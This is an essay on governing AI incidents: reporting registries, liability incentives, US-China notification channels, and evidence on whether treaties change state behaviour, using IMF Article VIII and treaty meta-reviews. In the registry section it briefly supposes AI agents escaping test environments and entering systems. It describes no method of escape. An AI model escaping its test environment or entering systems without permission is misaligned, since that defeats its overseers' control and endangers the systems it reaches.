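On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international oversight body with a registry of security incidents, which they wanted to become public eventually. They considered voluntary commitments by companies inadequate. Report noted that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

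Unlike a warning channel, a registry can reveal patterns across incidents. If agents from three developers escape from the same kind of test environment, each company sees one odd event, while analysts with all three reports see a common flaw. Comparing reports requires shared definitions and a compatible format, as Gomez and Machado stress, so the OECD's form could be useful even to governments outside the OECD.

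One objection to a broad reporting trigger is that officials would receive more reports than they could review. Suppose developers notice 1,000 odd events a month, ten of them serious. A broad trigger that covers nine of the serious events and a tenth of the rest produces 108 reports, 8% of them serious. A narrow trigger that covers six serious events and 1% of the rest produces about 16 reports, 38% of them serious, but misses four serious events instead of one. The Future Society recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary reports for near misses, which seems sensible as long as someone reads the voluntary reports.

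Companies also fear lawsuits. Suppose a developer loses 10 in damages and business if it admits an incident or if the incident comes out anyway, and there is a 20% chance that it comes out if the developer keeps quiet. Silence costs 2 on average. To make silence cost as much as reporting, the government would need to add a penalty of 40 for concealed incidents that come out. If the law instead reduced the cost of a prompt report to 2, reporting would cost no more on average than silence, even without a penalty.

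Aviation achieves something similar by separating investigation from punishment. The White House task force combines the two. It expects companies to report at once, repair the damage and cooperate fully with law enforcement, and one of its co-chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies. The task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to the software company Emergent in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. If this is right, the administration has noticed the problem, but a recommendation to agencies would not stop private lawsuits.

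Too much protection for incident reports can deny people harmed by an AI system the evidence they need to claim compensation. The Future Society's participants worried that developers, operators and customers could already blame each other until nobody was held responsible. A fair compromise, borrowed from aviation, would protect the report itself but not the underlying facts, which a court could still establish from other evidence.

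The need for secrecy is the most serious objection to incident reporting between the United States and China. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two governments protected sensitive information, and Kyle Chan suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. A short notice could list which systems an agent had entered, when, and whether the developer had stopped it, without naming the model or explaining how the agent got in.

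But the recipient has to decide whether to believe the notice. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government that had attacked deliberately could also call the attack an accident. The recipient would want logs as proof, but these might reveal how capable the model was and how to get past its safeguards. An outside investigator could examine the logs and report only whether they supported the sender's account, but neither government has yet named an investigator that both would trust.

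## Whether regimes cause agreement or only record it

Governments that would report AI incidents anyway have the least reason to avoid a duty to report them. Suppose ten careful countries report 90% of their incidents and ten careless ones report 30%, whether or not they sign a reporting agreement. Eight careful countries and two careless ones sign. If every country has the same number of incidents, the signatories report 78% of theirs and the other countries 42%. The gap of 36 percentage points comes entirely from which countries signed, though it looks like an effect of the agreement.

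Because of selection effects, a regime can get credit for cooperation that its members would have practised anyway. This problem could affect most of the precedents from aviation, shipping and banking, because governments helped write the rules in those fields and chose whether to accept them.

### Keeping easy promises

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, argued that states mostly keep their treaties with little need for enforcement. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administrations or unexpected social and economic change, and recommended discussion and technical help over punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was high but thought it proved much less than these scholars claimed.

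"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" compares governments to a school orchestra. A school board member cuts rehearsals by 75%, counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more than in a neighbouring district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that they agreed to things they would have done anyway.

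To judge a treaty, one has to know its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues gave the example of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of high tariffs forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the treaty's benefits. If states are unwilling to punish each other much, they will mostly sign shallow treaties and comply with them.

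The SALT II arms control treaty of 1979 shows that an ambitious-looking agreement can be shallow. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their missile launchers and bombers. But by 1985 each side could have 40% more land-based missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and with the cruise missiles allowed on bombers, its total number of nuclear weapons could rise by 50–70%. These limits were close to what both governments already planned, so good compliance would have been little evidence of the treaty's influence.

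Deep rules can also achieve high compliance. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships discharged many times the legal amount. In 1978 IMO's members instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly all owners installed them. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a day's detention cost its owner about $20,000.

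The same organisation had overseen the discharge limits for most of the earlier period, so having a standing body was not enough. Its members had to find a rule that inspectors could check, and port states had to be willing to detain ships.

### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

The best-known statistical test of the selection effect concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports. A government that is short of foreign currency may be tempted to ration it anyway. Countries can belong to the IMF without accepting Article VIII, but they can't formally withdraw their acceptance. The IMF doesn't directly reward governments for accepting or punish those that refuse.

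In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons argued that signing an agreement constrains a government, because investors think less of governments that break their word. Her data covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year.

| | Observations | With restrictions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country had signed** | 1,354 | 350 | 26% |
| **Country had not signed** | 1,746 | 1,326 | 76% |

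The raw gap is 50 percentage points. After allowing for differences in economic growth, currency reserves and other measured conditions, Simmons estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 points less likely.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that many governments changed their policy before they signed. The share of governments with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years before signing. IMF staff usually urged a government to sign only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions. A finance minister might therefore have lifted restrictions and signed because he or she had come to believe in open markets, and the data don't measure ministers' beliefs.

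Her model has three equations. The first predicts whether a country signs, the second whether a signatory restricts payments, and the third whether a non-signatory does. Let *μ* be the unmeasured reasons to sign and *ε* the unmeasured reasons to restrict. An ordinary regression assumes that the two are unrelated, so that Cov(*ε*, *μ*) = 0. A belief in open markets raises *μ* and lowers *ε*, which makes the covariance negative, and the regression then counts the belief's effect as an effect of signing.

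Von Stein estimated this correlation instead of assuming it was zero. The estimate was −0.53 for signatories, which is strong evidence of selection, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which could be due to chance. After this correction, signing made restrictions 13 points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect from the second year on. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens governments, by letting those that would keep payments open anyway identify themselves to investors.

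Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government may sign because it intends to comply, and later resist a temptation to break the treaty because it has signed. It may also lift restrictions early because it plans to sign, so part of the drop in restrictions before signing would be an effect of the treaty.

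The same ambiguity weakens another conclusion that Downs and colleagues reached. They considered the Montreal Protocol shallow, partly because most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. But companies may have made those cuts because they expected the treaty.

Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's signing equation. One variable marked the years after a country had signed, so it predicted signing almost perfectly, and the standard method can't produce reliable estimates when that happens. They then reran her model with both correlations set to zero, which removes only the correction for selection. For countries one year past their last restriction, the estimated effect rose only from 13 to 16 points. Simmons's original method gave 26 points for the same countries. Most of the difference between 13 and 26 points therefore came from other choices, above all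 how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins compared new signatories with similar countries that had not signed. They divided the data into six-year windows and looked for pairs with the same number of years of restrictions in the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They estimated that chance from income, trade, democracy and other measured conditions, including signs of a government's commitment to open markets. Of 66 signatories, between 42 and 47 had a suitable match. Signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the year after signing, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledged that matching can't remove unmeasured differences.

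In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) returned to the dispute with a model that allows for unmeasured causes but makes weaker assumptions about how they are distributed. They found that signing reduced the probability of restrictions by an average of about 6 percentage points for countries that signed, and would have reduced it by 10.5 points for those that didn't. They took this difference as evidence of screening, because non-signatories would have had to change more. The effect on signatories was smaller than Simmons had estimated but lasted for at least ten years.

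| Estimate | Treatment of selection | Fall in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw comparison** | None | 50 points |
| **Simmons, 2000** | Controls for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| **Von Stein, 2005** | Models unmeasured causes | 13 points at first, then almost nothing |
| **Simmons and Hopkins, 2005** | Matches similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |
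| **Braumoeller and colleagues, 2018** | Models unmeasured causes more flexibly | About 6 points for signatories |

The lasting but modest effect seems the most plausible of these results. In simulations with a hidden cause, matching missed the true effect by 41–145%, while the flexible model of Braumoeller and colleagues missed it by at most 7%. But they designed these simulations themselves, and their model is meant to handle hidden causes. It is sobering that competent researchers found effects ranging from almost nothing to 27 points in much the same records.

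For AI forums, the more serious limitation is that every country in the data already belonged to the IMF. The studies measure the effect of signing Article VIII among existing members, so they can't show what the regime itself achieved. IMF staff met each government regularly and pressed it to lift restrictions long before asking it to sign. If that persuasion worked, the estimates miss part of the regime's effect. The data also can't show how governments agree on a text, because Article VIII dates from 1944.

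### What evaluations of other treaties found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies, which contained 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, only treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed signs of working better. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

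This last finding is discouraging for AI governance, since the OECD's reporting framework for developers relies mainly on published answers. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the review's published plan, had already listed enforcement and policy area among the comparisons to make, so the finding is unlikely to be a chance pattern that the researchers noticed afterwards.

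But the way the researchers combined the results limits what the review can show. The 82 studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, so the researchers divided each estimate by its standard error to get a Z-statistic. Suppose one treaty reduces violations by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.25, and another reduces them by 10 points, with a standard error of 5. The first gets a Z-statistic of 4 and the second only 2, although the second treaty's estimated effect is ten times as large. The method measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, and large data sets make even small effects stand out. Trade treaties may have scored well partly because governments keep excellent records of imports and exports.

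Combining studies doesn't remove a selection effect they share. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies linked to poorer human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. Nearly every country has ratified this convention, so researchers also have very few non-members to compare with members.

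The review's results on negotiation bear more directly on whether forums help. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations had measurable effects, but those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Smaller groups produced more effective treaties, and Poirier told Nautilus that fewer than about five countries seemed to work best. He said greater commitment and a stronger sense of accountability might explain this, but acknowledged that such countries may be like-minded from the start. Like-minded countries might have behaved the same way without a treaty.

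Studies also found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty. Hoffman reported that effects were much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty came into force. He and his colleagues think that negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments regard as normal. If so, regular talks could be useful even when they produce nothing binding. The IMF data suggest another explanation, that governments tend to sign at about the time they are changing their policy anyway.

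### Organisations that stop functioning

Lessons drawn from ICAO, IMO or the Basel Committee come from organisations that survived. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist by 2015.

Others continue to exist without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray classified about 52% of the international economic organisations she studied as alive and working towards their goals, about 10% as dead, and about 38% as "zombies", which still operated at some level but made little progress.

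These shares show that a body that meets regularly may achieve very little. Comparing only the successful standing bodies with all one-off meetings, good and bad, will make standing bodies look better than they are. The shares don't give the odds of success for an AI forum, because Gray studied economic organisations, many of them regional, and an organisation can also close because another has taken over its work, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations.

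A forum's survival is therefore poor evidence that it helps its members agree. For WAICO or the network of AI institutes, better evidence would be how often members finish the texts they start and whether anyone uses them.

### Agreement, depth and compliance

A forum can do well by one measure and badly by another, and much of the disagreement about regimes comes from treating three outcomes as one:

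- whether governments agree on a text, and how long they take
- how much the text requires them to change
- whether they then do what it says

Most of the studies above measure the third, while negotiators over AI standards first need to know about the other two.

Suppose one forum negotiates mostly easy texts, each worth 1 with full compliance. It reaches agreement in 90% of its negotiations, and members comply 95% of the time. A second forum attempts harder texts, each worth 5 with full compliance. It reaches agreement in 30% of its negotiations, and members comply 60% of the time. The first forum has higher rates of agreement and compliance, but its average value per negotiation is about 0.86 (0.9 × 1 × 0.95), compared with 0.90 (0.3 × 5 × 0.6) for the second.

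Governments agreed on both kinds of tanker rule, so the rules differed mainly in compliance. SALT II required little change from what its parties would have done anyway. Developers agreed to the Seoul commitments on AI thresholds quickly, partly because each could choose its own threshold. Someone who counted only signatures would have rated Seoul a greater success than a long dispute over a single binding number.

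The type of standard affects which outcome matters most. If choosing a common test method is a coordination problem, members will keep to the method without enforcement, so high compliance is weak evidence that the forum made a difference. The forum did make a difference if, without it, members would have found a common method later or not at all. For a burdensome threshold, compliance is informative only if the threshold requires developers to do something they would otherwise have avoided.

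Selection can also distort comparisons of how quickly negotiations reach agreement. Governments may take easy subjects to a standing body because they expect a quick result, which would make such bodies look faster than they are. They may also take difficult subjects there after every other attempt has failed, which would make the bodies look slower. The average time to agreement does not show which effect is larger.

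### Why the results may not carry over to AI

An average over 133 countries is weak evidence about the United States and China, the two countries that matter most in advanced AI. Signing Article VIII could have made restrictions 6 percentage points less likely on average without affecting the largest economies. A study of AI agreements would have the same limitation, since the United States and China would be only two of many observations.

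Private companies also hold much of the evidence. IMF staff could learn about a currency restriction from a government's own regulations and from businesses that couldn't pay their suppliers. An AI developer can keep its test results and incident logs private, and even an outside evaluator may need the company's consent to publish. Researchers who relied on the material companies released might find good compliance mainly among those that chose to reveal it. Governments also have to make companies act to fulfill an AI agreement, whereas they can meet most of their Article VIII commitment by not restricting payments.

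The IMF data cover thirty years under one unchanged rule. AI tests change so often that researchers might have only a few observations of each, and compliance could appear to rise only because a new test was easier.

The military value of AI is the hardest difference to assess. A government that restricts payments mostly hurts its own economy and its trading partners, while one that secretly develops a better model for cyberattacks may gain an advantage over a rival. Results for trade treaties are therefore a poor guide to limits on dangerous capabilities. Arms control is a closer comparison, but Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect for security treaties, and there are too few nuclear powers for convincing statistics. Experience from trade and technical standards probably applies better to common formats for test results, which have less military value.

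### Comparing similar texts inside and outside standing bodies

A direct test would measure how long governments take to agree on similar texts in standing bodies and in one-off negotiations. Incident-report forms are a good candidate because governments have negotiated them in several fields. Researchers would pair texts by subject, number of parties and burden on those parties, and record whether the main rivals took part. They would measure from the date a government formally proposed the text, because measuring from the first official draft would leave out the months that a one-off meeting spends choosing a chair and agreeing on procedures.

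Any comparison of how quickly standing bodies and one-off meetings reach agreement has to include the negotiations that failed. Suppose a standing body tries to negotiate ten texts, finishes five in an average of twelve months and abandons the rest. One-off meetings try another ten and finish nine in an average of twenty months. Counting only finished texts would make the standing body look much faster, even though it produced just over half as many agreements.

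Researchers need to score the depth of an agreement separately, because a forum could otherwise appear to speed up agreement simply by accepting weaker terms. Before the talks begin, they could record what each government already does. Once the text is final, they could count how many governments would have to change their practice to comply. The scoring should be done by people who don't know which forum produced the text.

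Suppose a standing body reduces the time to agreement by a third compared with one-off negotiations, and that about two-thirds of negotiations of each kind take between half and twice the typical time for that kind. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 46 texts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI forums have produced far fewer comparable texts, so a study would have to include other fields, such as aviation and health, where one-off negotiations may be hard to find.

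Even then, governments would have chosen the venues themselves. Simcoe reduced a similar problem in his study of internet standards by comparing documents from the same working group. The AI institutes plan more guidance anyway, so they could go further. They could list pairs of equally difficult, low-stakes topics and draw lots to decide which topic in each pair goes to an existing working group and which to a new group with no inherited procedures or drafts. A few pairs would not settle the matter, but chance, rather than the members' expectations, would have decided where each negotiation took place. The experiment would still cover only test methods, since no government is likely to accept a randomly chosen venue for negotiating a limit on its most advanced models.
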